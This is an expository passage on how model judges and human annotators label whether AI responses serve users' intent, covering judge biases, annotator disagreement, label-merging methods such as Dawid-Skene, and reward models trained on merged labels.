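Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is more useful than this suggests, and that model judges fail to detect the improvement. They planted errors in good responses to difficult prompts, then asked models to revise them with and without feedback explaining the problem. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. In cases where Gemini fixed the error only with feedback, a stronger model comparing the two revisions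 chose the fixed one just 54.6% of the time.

They repeated the test with objections from real conversations. First they had a model remove feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as the vegan request. This left 47.9% of the feedback. This filtering makes sense for training a general assistant, but someone labelling intent fidelity would want to keep the personal objections, because they may reveal what a particular user left unsaid.

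On the remaining cases, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These results are less reliable than those for planted errors because a model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors to 0.24 on real objections. The researchers knew exactly what a correct response to a planted error should contain, but for a real objection the model often had to infer what would have satisfied the user from their complaint alone.

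## Labels from model judges

A model judge can label every response in a dataset, including those whose users never reacted, though its labels are still third-party. In *COMPORCA*, Glass and Miron (2026) used a judge to label all 4,233,923 examples in OpenOrca, a public collection of requests and model responses for training language models. The judge labelled each response by whether it complied with the request.

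### How CompOrca labelled 4.2 million responses

Glass and Miron used LongCat-2.0, a model anyone can download, as the judge. They showed it each request and response in full but left out the system prompt, which contains standing instructions to the model that wrote the response. A judge of intent fidelity would need those instructions and anything else known about the user.

The prompt defined two labels. "Refusal" meant that the response withheld all or most of the requested content, whether for ethical reasons or because of a claimed inability to help. "Compliance" meant any real attempt, even a wrong or poor one. The judge had to return only the label, without reasoning.

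Language models normally choose words with some randomness, so a judge can label the same response differently on different runs. LongCat-2.0 labelled every example five times, once with the randomness turned off and four times with it on. All five labels were compliance for 94.75% of examples and refusal for 1.28%. The other 3.97% got mixed labels. More than half of the examples labelled as refusals in any single run did not get that label in all five.

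**Validation.** Glass labelled 450 examples, 150 from each of these three groups, without seeing the judge's votes. A volunteer with 15 minutes of coaching relabelled 150 of them. Both followed a codebook of rulings on difficult cases. They agreed on 96.7% of those 150 examples, with a kappa of 0.93.

**Scale.** The full run took 21 million classifications and about 101 hours.

### How well the judge matched the human labels

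The unanimous labels matched the human labels on 97.3% of the compliance examples and 86.7% of the refusals. Refusals were much more common in the sample than in the full collection. After Glass and Miron reweighted the results to correct for this, overall agreement was 97.2%.

High agreement is easy to reach here because refusals are rare. Labelling every unanimous example "compliance" would have matched the human labels about 96.2% of the time. After reweighting, the judge's kappa was only 0.44. The annotators' kappa of 0.93 comes from the unweighted sample, so the two can't be compared directly. Without reweighting, the judge's kappa on unanimous examples was 0.84.

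Split votes were much less reliable. When one or two of the five votes were for refusal, the majority label was "compliance", but the human label was more often "refusal". The majority label matched the human label on only 44.7% of the examples with one refusal vote and 39.5% of those with two.

Voting didn't make the labels more accurate, either. Across all 450 examples, the majority of five votes matched the human label 82.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a single vote. The votes did help identify doubtful examples, and discarding those raised agreement to 92.0%. Discarding them works for cleaning training data, but a developer who did so when testing a monitor would lose many of the hardest cases.

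The choice of judge mattered more than the number of votes. Glass and Miron gave the same prompt to another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which matched only 50.7% of the human labels. It usually labeled a response such as "The context does not provide an answer" as compliance. Under the codebook, this is noncompliance unless the request listed it as an option, but the judges' prompt didn't include that rule. LongCat-2.0 may have done better partly because its interpretation of the prompt happened to fit the codebook.

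### From compliance to what the user wanted

Compliance is easier to label than intent fidelity because an annotator can usually see from the exchange whether the response attempted the task. Both answers to the coffee question comply. The codebook counts even a confident, made-up answer as compliance, so the annotator doesn't need to know the facts or the user.

The two kinds of label can also conflict. If a document doesn't contain the answer to a user's question, most users would rather be told so than get an invented answer. But the codebook marks the honest response as noncompliant and the invented one as compliant. CompOrca's high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well judges can label intent.

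In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) gave their judges a task closer to intent fidelity. Language models with assigned personality traits played users booking hotels and restaurants through an AI assistant. Two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, compared pairs of dialogues and chose the assistant that the user would probably find more satisfying. Two people did the same task for each of 175 pairs.

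| Ratings compared | Judge with person | Person with person |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 59.0% (kappa 0.34) | 47.4% (kappa 0.19) |
| Ties excluded | 76.3% (kappa 0.53) | 65.1% (kappa 0.30) |

Ties account for some of the disagreement. People answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings, while the two judges declared ties on 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. With ties excluded, the judges agreed with people 83.2% of the time on pairs where both judges made the same choice.

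### How a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by consistently giving the answer that most people lean toward. Suppose that for every pair of dialogues, each person independently chooses the more popular one with probability p. If two people agree 65.1% of the time, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.651, so p ≈ 0.775. A judge that always chose the more popular dialogue would therefore agree with each person 77.5% of the time, close to the measured 76.3%. The match is approximate because excluding ties leaves slightly different pairs in each comparison. Two people agree less often because either of them can depart from the popular answer, while this judge never does.

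Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, show the same advantage for judgments about groups. They asked models what percentage of women, for example, would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with ratings by at least 50 members of the group. One model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own ratings. In their analysis, a model's estimate is better than one member's rating when

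b² + v < V

where b is the model's average error, v is the random variation in its estimates, and V is the variation in opinion within the group. A model can meet this condition easily when members of the group disagree with each other.

An intent-fidelity label, however, is about one person. A judge could have the exact percentage of people asking the coffee question who have hypertension and still be unable to identify which of them the antioxidant answer failed. If most are healthy, a judge working from the text alone would be most accurate by passing every answer, but it would then miss every failure.

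The dialogue study can't show whether the judges correctly identified what users wanted, because no real user rated the assistants. But it can show how often they identified the hidden trait assigned to each simulated user. The judges named the three most evident of ten traits in each dialogue, so random guessing would include the assigned trait 30% of the time. They did much better than that for most traits, but included the right one for only 28.3% of introverted users and 3.1% of "closed" users (those not open to new experiences). Both kinds of user wrote short messages that gave few clues. The judges still rarely declared a tie when asked which assistant a user would prefer.

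### The Alternative Annotator Test

A developer who wants to replace annotators with a judge needs to know how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the judge with each annotator in turn:

1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels it too.
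2. The researcher sets one annotator aside and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the remaining people. If they do equally well, both get credit.
3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the judge got credit and the share on which the annotator did.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the savings from using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
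5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, suppose a judge agrees better with the remaining people on 8 of 100 items, the annotator does on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the judge gets credit on 88% of items and the annotator on 92%. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge has to beat 82%. Its 88% is not significantly higher (p ≈ 0.09), so it doesn't win. With an allowance of 0.2, it has to beat only 72% and wins easily. A judge can therefore pass despite being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

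If a judge passes, a researcher can conclude that it is a reasonable alternative to hiring another annotator from the same pool, for this task and at this allowance. Passing doesn't show that the labels are correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that when agreement means giving the same label, a judge can get a perfect score by always predicting the annotators' majority vote. If most annotators assume that the coffee drinker is healthy, such a judge's labels will reflect that assumption too.

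Whether a model passes also depends on what it is asked to rate. At least one of the six models tested, which included GPT-4o, passed on nine of the ten datasets with some prompting method. But on a dataset about emotional support for queer young people, every model passed when rating sensitivity and failed on four of the ten qualities. The qualities that models struggled with often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

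The original test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the judge's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the swap. By default, the judge passes if the swap raises disagreement by significantly less than 10%. With step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The pass rate rose to 47% when each model used its best prompting method.

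Omar and colleagues could check these verdicts against reliable labels on one image dataset. The test passed eight of the nine judge setups that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. But it can't detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators. In simulations, even a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The dialogue study had a human kappa of 0.19 and only two ratings per pair, so it would not meet the test's requirements.

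A judge can also pass overall and still be a poor match for some demographic groups. On a dataset of safety ratings, four judges passed when compared with all annotators together. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed for Latinx annotators.

### Leniency, position and length

Model judges tend to be lenient, as Hong and colleagues found when they compared models' verdicts with users' feedback. CompOrca's errors also tend to be lenient. Glass found that 4 of 150 sampled examples with five compliance votes were noncompliant, while 20 of 150 with five refusal votes were compliant. Examples with five compliance votes are about 74 times as numerous, so these error rates imply roughly 107,000 noncompliant examples labeled compliant and 7,200 compliant examples labeled noncompliant. By this estimate, the unanimous labels identify only about 30%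 of the noncompliant examples, though Glass and Miron caution that four examples are too few to rely on.

The order of two responses can affect which one a judge chooses. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare responses in both orders. The judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases. Judges choosing at random would do so half the time, so the order must have influenced them.

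These were 2024 models, and stronger judges do better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), reversing the order changed 32.0% of choices by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 14.7% by the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models flipped their choices 13.6% of the time when given identical comparisons again. But Yang and colleagues ran their judges with very little randomness, so inconsistency probably doesn't explain all of their result.

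A common remedy for position bias is to show the judge the two responses in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, although this also discards any real preference between them. Labelling each response separately avoids the problem.

Judges can also favor longer responses. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding harmless padding, and the measured bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Even the smaller bias matters for intent fidelity, because a judge that rewards padding will pass some responses that users dislike for being too long.

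### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge may often choose responses from its own model family because it is biased or because those responses are better. Awuni and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing how different judges rated the same family's responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% of the available support, about 7.6 percentage points more than the other three judges' average of 54.4%. All four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. No judge rated its own responses, because each family supplied one model to write and another to judge.

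Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, word by word, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers more favorably than outside judges did, and that hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no self-preference when ten models rated anonymous selections from a shared list of story constraints. The selections contained none of the models' own writing. Both results would make sense if judges respond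 to familiar style, because hiding a name leaves the style in place, while using a shared list removes it. Names still mattered in the second study when they were shown. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

A developer can reduce this bias by using a judge from a different family than the model it rates. The judge and the monitor can still make the same mistakes.

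### When the judge and the monitor make the same mistake

Model errors are often far from independent. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between errors when one model voted repeatedly, where 0 means the errors were independent and 1 means the votes were always right or wrong together. On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

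Correlation this high removes most of the benefit of voting. If a judge is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right 97% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the formula that Yang and colleagues use gives only 86%. Mixing model families doesn't guarantee independent errors, since mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

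The same dependence can distort the evaluation of a monitor. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses failed the user. An outsider can recognize 25 of the failures from the exchange, while the other 25 depend on a fact the user didn't mention, such as hypertension. The judge marks only the first 25 as failures. A developer uses the judge's labels to test two monitors. The first is built on a similar model and makes the same guesses as the judge. The second also has access to the user's earlier conversations, some of which mention blood pressure. Neither flags any good responses.

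| | Monitor similar to the judge | Monitor with more information |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures flagged | 25 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Hidden failures flagged | 0 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| True recall | 50% | 70% |
| Recall according to the judge's labels | 100% | 80% |
| Correct flags recorded as false alarms | 0 | 15 |

The developer would choose the first monitor, even though it misses half of the failures. More labels from the judge wouldn't help, because they would contain the same error.

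Benchmarks about hidden needs can have a similar weakness when the same model writes the test and scores the answers. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tests whether assistants notice facts that make a request unsuitable. For example, a user asks for a seafood restaurant to visit with a friend, but the user's records show that the friend is allergic to shellfish. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the user profiles, requests, facts and reference explanations, and then judged other models' answers against those explanations. Any mistake it made about what users need could therefore affect both the test and the scoring.

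Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by reviewing the material themselves and asking others to check it. The outside checkers agreed with 93.3% of the labels for whether a request was suitable. But checking finished cases can't reveal kinds of conflict that the model never generated.

PACE, however, shows how a judge can have better information than the system it evaluates. The judge is given the few facts that decide each request, about four on average, while the assistant has to find them among roughly 2,000. A developer could similarly give the judge information that the monitor won't have, such as a purpose the user wrote down beforehand or a later message explaining what they meant.

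## Why annotators disagree and what merging their labels hides

Suppose five annotators label the antioxidant answer to the coffee question, and three pass it while two fail it. The developer usually wants one label per response, and how to merge the five labels depends on why the annotators disagreed.

### Mistakes, guesses and tastes

Some annotators make mistakes. They misread a response, press the wrong button or overlook a false statement.

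Other annotators guess differently about the user. The two who failed the coffee answer may have pictured someone with hypertension. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which is about toxic online comments, explains that raters who lack context have to infer it and may infer it differently. For example, a rater who assumes a comment is a reply to another toxic comment might not consider it toxic.

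Annotators can also disagree because their tastes differ. Two of them may picture the same healthy coffee drinker, but one prefers a short answer and the other a detailed one. An intent-fidelity label should depend on how much detail this user wanted, not on the annotator's own taste. But an annotator who knows nothing about the user may have little else to base the label on.

Adding annotators corrects only independent mistakes. When most annotators guess wrongly about the user, as with the misleading prompts described earlier, a larger group only makes the wrong verdict more certain. When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, a larger group shows how common each taste is but not which one the user has. Developers can fix both problems only by learning more about the user.

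Random variation may still account for a large share of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. If each answer is an independent draw, two annotators with identical views would disagree just as often. That is close to the 27% disagreement among OpenAI's annotators, though the tasks were different. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators sometimes answer without any underlying preference, which may explain some of this variation. In those cases, merging their answers can't recover a preference.

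### Diverging preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagree about which of two responses is better. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had published only merged labels. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with language models.

MultiPref's annotators chose the better of two responses and said whether it was slightly or significantly better, or they marked a tie. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately on a five-point scale, so the researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight.

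| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, so these values aren't directly comparable with the ordinary kappas in earlier sections.

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled the causes in 50 new pairs from each.

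| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (length and level of detail) | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Differences between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Claims about what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
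| One response complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to more than 100%. One prompt in the "underspecified" category told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have wanted either.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and interpretations rather than annotator error. The evidence against annotator error is weaker. The "errors" category covers faults in the responses, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. No category covers annotators who misread the prompt or pressed the wrong button. The researchers inferred causes by reading the responses, and two responses almost always differ in length or format, so they could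 easily have mistaken an annotator's mistake for a difference in taste. The sample was also small, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other on the full set of causes for each pair, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

The 20% to 22% for underspecified tasks probably understates how often annotators made different guesses about the user. Disagreements about complexity arose when the two responses assumed different levels of expertise, and only the user knows which level was right. Sometimes only the user knows the right length, too. In both datasets, some annotators may have chosen the response they would like to read and others the one they thought the user needed, and the final label doesn't record which.

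### Asking annotators to check their own labels

Annotators can also find slips by reviewing their own work. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and explanations with names removed and judged whether each explanation made sense.

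Annotators still supported 89% of their own explanations. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still supported it, and 38% of the sentence pairs had at least one error. Removing the labels that annotators no longer supported raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators supported instead raised it to 0.69.

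Mistakes therefore caused much of the disagreement, but even the strictest filter left an average of 1.28 labels per pair, where 1 means no variation. The researchers also describe earlier studies of the same task in which disagreement persisted with 50 or 100 annotators per item. These figures don't give a typical error rate, because the researchers chose sentence pairs that people had already disagreed about. The others' explanations may also have persuaded some annotators to change their minds about labels that weren't wrong.

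The method would suit intent-fidelity labels because an explanation can show what the annotator assumed. For example, an annotator who writes "Ignores the risk to blood pressure" is guessing something about the coffee drinker, and the label "failure" alone wouldn't show that.

### Giving evaluators the missing context

If different guesses about the user cause disagreement, giving annotators the same facts should reduce it. Malaviya and colleagues tested this with the underspecified queries described in the first section. Language models wrote about nine clarifying questions for each query, such as "Do you have hypertension?", along with possible answers. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent user.

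The researchers compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models writing the responses nor the evaluators had the invented answers. In the second, only the evaluators had them. In the third, both did. Three people judged each of 100 queries per pair and condition, and five model judges evaluated all 1,881. Agreement is the share of evaluators who gave the majority verdict.

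| Who had the context | Agreement among people | Agreement among model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66–71% | 64–73% |
| Evaluators only | 71–75% | 75–81% |
| Evaluators and responding models | 74–76% | 75–76% |

Malaviya and colleagues summarize the gains as roughly 3 to 10 percentage points for model judges and 3 to 5 for people. Only one of the six human gains was statistically significant, an 8.7-point rise in agreement on one pair of models in the third condition. All six gains for model judges were significant.

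The second condition is the cleanest test because it used the same responses as the first and changed only what the evaluators knew. People's agreement rose by 2.7 to 5.3 points. If different guesses about the user had caused most of their disagreement, supplying the facts should have removed most of it. Mistakes and differences in taste probably account for much of what remained.

The percentages make agreement look stronger than it was. Three people choosing at random between two responses would score 75% on this measure, because all three would match a quarter of the time and two of the three would match the rest of the time. If they chose "tie" as often as each response, they would score 63%. Human agreement was within or just above this 63–75% range under every condition.

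The small human gain may have other causes. Nine facts about a user are a lot to weigh, and evaluators could agree on all of them but disagree about which mattered most. People's agreement was 77% to 83% when one response satisfied more of the stated needs than the other, so context seems to help most when it clearly favors one response. People also declared more ties in the third condition, which the researchers suggest happened when both responses used the context well.

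Context also changed which model won. Without it, both people and model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o. When both the responding models and the evaluators had the context, people and model judges preferred GPT-4o, which won 53% of the human verdicts to Gemini's 33%. When only the evaluators had it, the model judges still switched to GPT-4o, but people didn't. People may therefore have switched because GPT-4o used the context better when writing its responses, rather than because they reinterpreted the same responses.

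Giving evaluators the same invented context about a user makes their labels more consistent but doesn't make them correct for the person who sent the query. If the invented user has hypertension and the real one doesn't, evaluators may all reject an answer that served the real user well.

### Reading indirect speech

People also disagree when the speaker's meaning is hidden behind polite or sarcastic wording. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 short scenarios for *CEI* in which someone speaks indirectly. Three students labelled the speaker's main emotion in each, choosing from eight. Fleiss' kappa was 0.21 overall, ranging from 0.06 for changes of subject to 0.25 for sarcasm. All three students agreed on 14% of scenarios, and all three differed on 31%. In one scenario, a person whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go". One student chose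 sadness, another surprise and the third joy.

The researchers argue that the disagreement is systematic and not just noise, but their evidence is thin. When all three students chose different emotions, all three emotions were negative 36% of the time. Three unrelated ratings would also all be negative that often if 71% of ratings were negative, and the scenarios mostly involve unpleasant situations. Disagreeing students chose closely related emotions 31.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% by chance, a difference within sampling error. The students also had no practice round and typically spent about a minute on each scenario.

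The low kappa shows that people can read a description of the situation and still disagree about what someone means. Choosing an emotion from a list of eight is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, and most prompts are more direct than sarcasm. But users can be indirect with an AI system too, for example when they write "that's one way to do it" about its code.

When all three students labeled a scenario differently, a trained adjudicator chose the label that the benchmark treats as correct. A developer who sees only the final labels can't tell those scenarios from the unanimous ones.

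### Four ways to merge a three-to-two split

The most common ways of merging labels give different results for the five annotators in the coffee example.

| Method | What it records |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Good |
| Discarding disputed items | Nothing |
| Dawid-Skene model | A probability of failure that depends on which annotators gave which labels |
| Keeping the full distribution | 40% failure, 60% good |

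**Majority vote.** This works well if the two dissenters made independent mistakes. If they pictured a different user, it records the more common guess.

**Discarding disputed items.** In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three annotators scored each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The team kept the three scores that agreed most, then dropped about 10% of samples because those scores were still too far apart. Together with other checks, this removed about half of all annotations. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, and to 0.791 after the final filter.

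Part of that rise is automatic. If five people label a response yes or no by flipping coins, at least three will always match, so keeping the three that agree most would turn random labels into perfect agreement. In the coffee example, the rule would produce a unanimous pass. HelpSteer2's five-point scale and smaller number of annotators weaken the effect, but its final kappa is still a poor measure of how often the original annotators agreed.

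As with CompOrca's split votes, discarding disputed items can remove the hardest cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are failures, and annotators disagree about 25 of these and 50 of the good responses. Dropping the 75 disputed responses leaves 925, of which only 25 are failures, and those are the easiest failures to recognize.

**Keeping the full distribution** preserves the split between annotators, along with any mistakes in it. The 40% is the share of annotators who labeled the answer a failure, not the probability that it failed this user. If two of the five happened to think of hypertension, the label would be 40% failure even if only 10% of people who ask the question have it.

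### How the Dawid-Skene model weighs annotators

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to combine several records of the same patient when nobody knew the true answers. Their model estimates how reliable each annotator is at the same time as it estimates the correct labels. For yes-or-no labels, the steps are as follows:

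1. Give each response a starting probability of failure, such as the share of annotators who flagged it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the prevalence of failures and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. A response with a 40% probability counts as 0.4 of a failure and 0.6 of a good response.
3. Use the new estimates to recalculate the probability that each response failed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

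Step 2 is the "maximization" and step 3 the "expectation" in the algorithm's full name, expectation-maximization. Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(failure) = πF / (πF + (1 − π)G)

Here π is prevalence, F is the probability that the annotators would give these labels to a failure, and G is the probability that they would give them to a good response.

In the coffee example, suppose the model has estimated a prevalence of 10%. The three annotators who passed the answer catch half of failures, while the two who flagged it catch 90%. All five wrongly flag 5% of good responses. Then F = 0.5³ × 0.9² ≈ 0.101 and G = 0.95³ × 0.05² ≈ 0.0021, so the probability of failure is 84%, even though most annotators passed the answer. If those two annotators instead wrongly flag 30% of good responses, G rises to 0.077 and the probability drops to 13%. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*,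 give a similar example in which two of three annotators choose a label that has only an 11% chance of being right.

Multiplying the annotators' probabilities in this way assumes that their answers are independent once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. Shared guesses violate this assumption. If most annotators habitually assume the user is healthy, the model counts their matching answers as separate pieces of evidence. It then lowers its estimate of the dissenters' accuracy, so they have less influence on the labels for other responses too.

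According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), the model does better than majority voting when most workers answer carelessly, because it can identify the few experts. It does worse when there are two types of item and some workers are experts in only one, because it gives those workers the most weight on both types and mislabels the type they don't know. A developer whose annotators know medicine but not programming could run into this problem. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that also estimates how difficult each item is. It recommends Dawid-Skene for combining labels from several language models with different biases, but the correlated errors described in the previous section would violate Dawid-Skene's main assumption.

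*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators from two groups with different views, 80% in the majority and 20% in the minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups differed on more items, majority voting and Dawid-Skene remained accurate for the majority's views but became less accurate for the minority's.

Their own model, NUTMEG, infers a separate correct label for each group while discounting careless annotators. It recovered most of both groups' views, though it was less accurate for the minority because it had fewer labels to learn from. The developer has to know which group each annotator belongs to, and the model assumes that careful members of a group always agree. For intent fidelity, even a perfect label for each group would not show which group's assumptions fit the user.

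### What reward models learn from merged labels

When a developer merges labels before training a reward model, a three-to-two split looks the same as a unanimous verdict. For a pair of responses whose scores differ by d, training on the majority's choice reduces −log σ(d), as it did for InstructGPT. This quantity keeps falling as d grows, so training always favors a wider gap. If the developer keeps all five labels, the quantity becomes

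−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6. The model then does best on this pair by giving the more popular response a 60% chance of being preferred.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways, starting from Llama 3 8B, and tested them on about 500 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average probability with which each model favored its chosen response, where 0.5 means no preference.

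| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Annotators mostly chose a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The models trained on majority labels were almost as confident about pairs that annotators disagreed on as about pairs they agreed on. On MultiPref, they were slightly more confident about the disputed pairs. Training on every label made the models less confident about all pairs but hardly improved their ability to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones in new data.

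A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent disagreement among annotators well. Two responses might have equal scores because everyone finds them equally good, or because half of the annotators strongly prefer one and half the other. The researchers therefore trained models to predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version, called Mean-Var, predicts an average score and a spread. It treats a pair as probably divisive when the averages are close and the spreads are wide.

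They used AUROC to measure how well each model separated divisive pairs from agreed ones. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: AUROC | MultiPref: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 0.458 | 66.3% | 0.482 | 68.3% |
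| Mean-Var | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Predicted distribution of ratings | – | – | 0.648 | 65.9% |

Accuracy here is how often the model preferred the same response as an annotator. The best distributional model on each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16, and Mean-Var did so with no loss of accuracy. But even an AUROC of 0.648 means the model ranks a divisive pair below an agreed one about 35% of the time. That may be good enough to choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but not to decide automatically which labels to trust. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) later trained similar models on the proportions of annotators who chose each response, using MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets.

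Model judges also pick winners when people are divided. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner for 73.8% of the pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. This can penalize a model for asking what the user meant. The researchers examined 50 of the most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark and found six that were underspecified and where a model had asked for clarification instead of answering. The judge marked the clarifying response as the loser in five of the six. If the user's request was unclear, the question may have been the most useful reply.

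### The case for a single label

The case for a single label is stronger for intent fidelity than for questions of taste, which may have no correct answer beyond what each person likes. For intent fidelity, one label is correct even when annotators disagree, and a monitor has to either flag a response or leave it alone.

Keeping every label also keeps the bad ones, and Ivey and colleagues point out that models trained on all annotations may give too much weight to mistakes and deliberately careless answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models tend to memorize such errors, and estimates that the share of noisy labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%. The higher figures are hard to interpret because a method that flags suspicious labels may also flag honest differences of opinion. The paper acknowledges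 that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

HelpSteer2 is the best practical argument for cleaning and merging. In June 2024, a reward model trained on its roughly 10,000 pairs scored 92.0%, the highest score at the time, on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. A smaller model, Llama 3 70B, scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. Wang and colleagues credit the quality of the data as well as their training method. The two datasets also contained responses from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding disagreement. RewardBench has one preferred response for every pair, so detecting disagreement among people wouldn't raise a model's score.

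### What a merged label can't restore

A developer can calculate a majority vote from individual labels at any time but can't recover how the annotators split from the majority vote alone. Zhang and colleagues could study HelpSteer2's disagreements only because its creators still had the labels they had left out of the original release.

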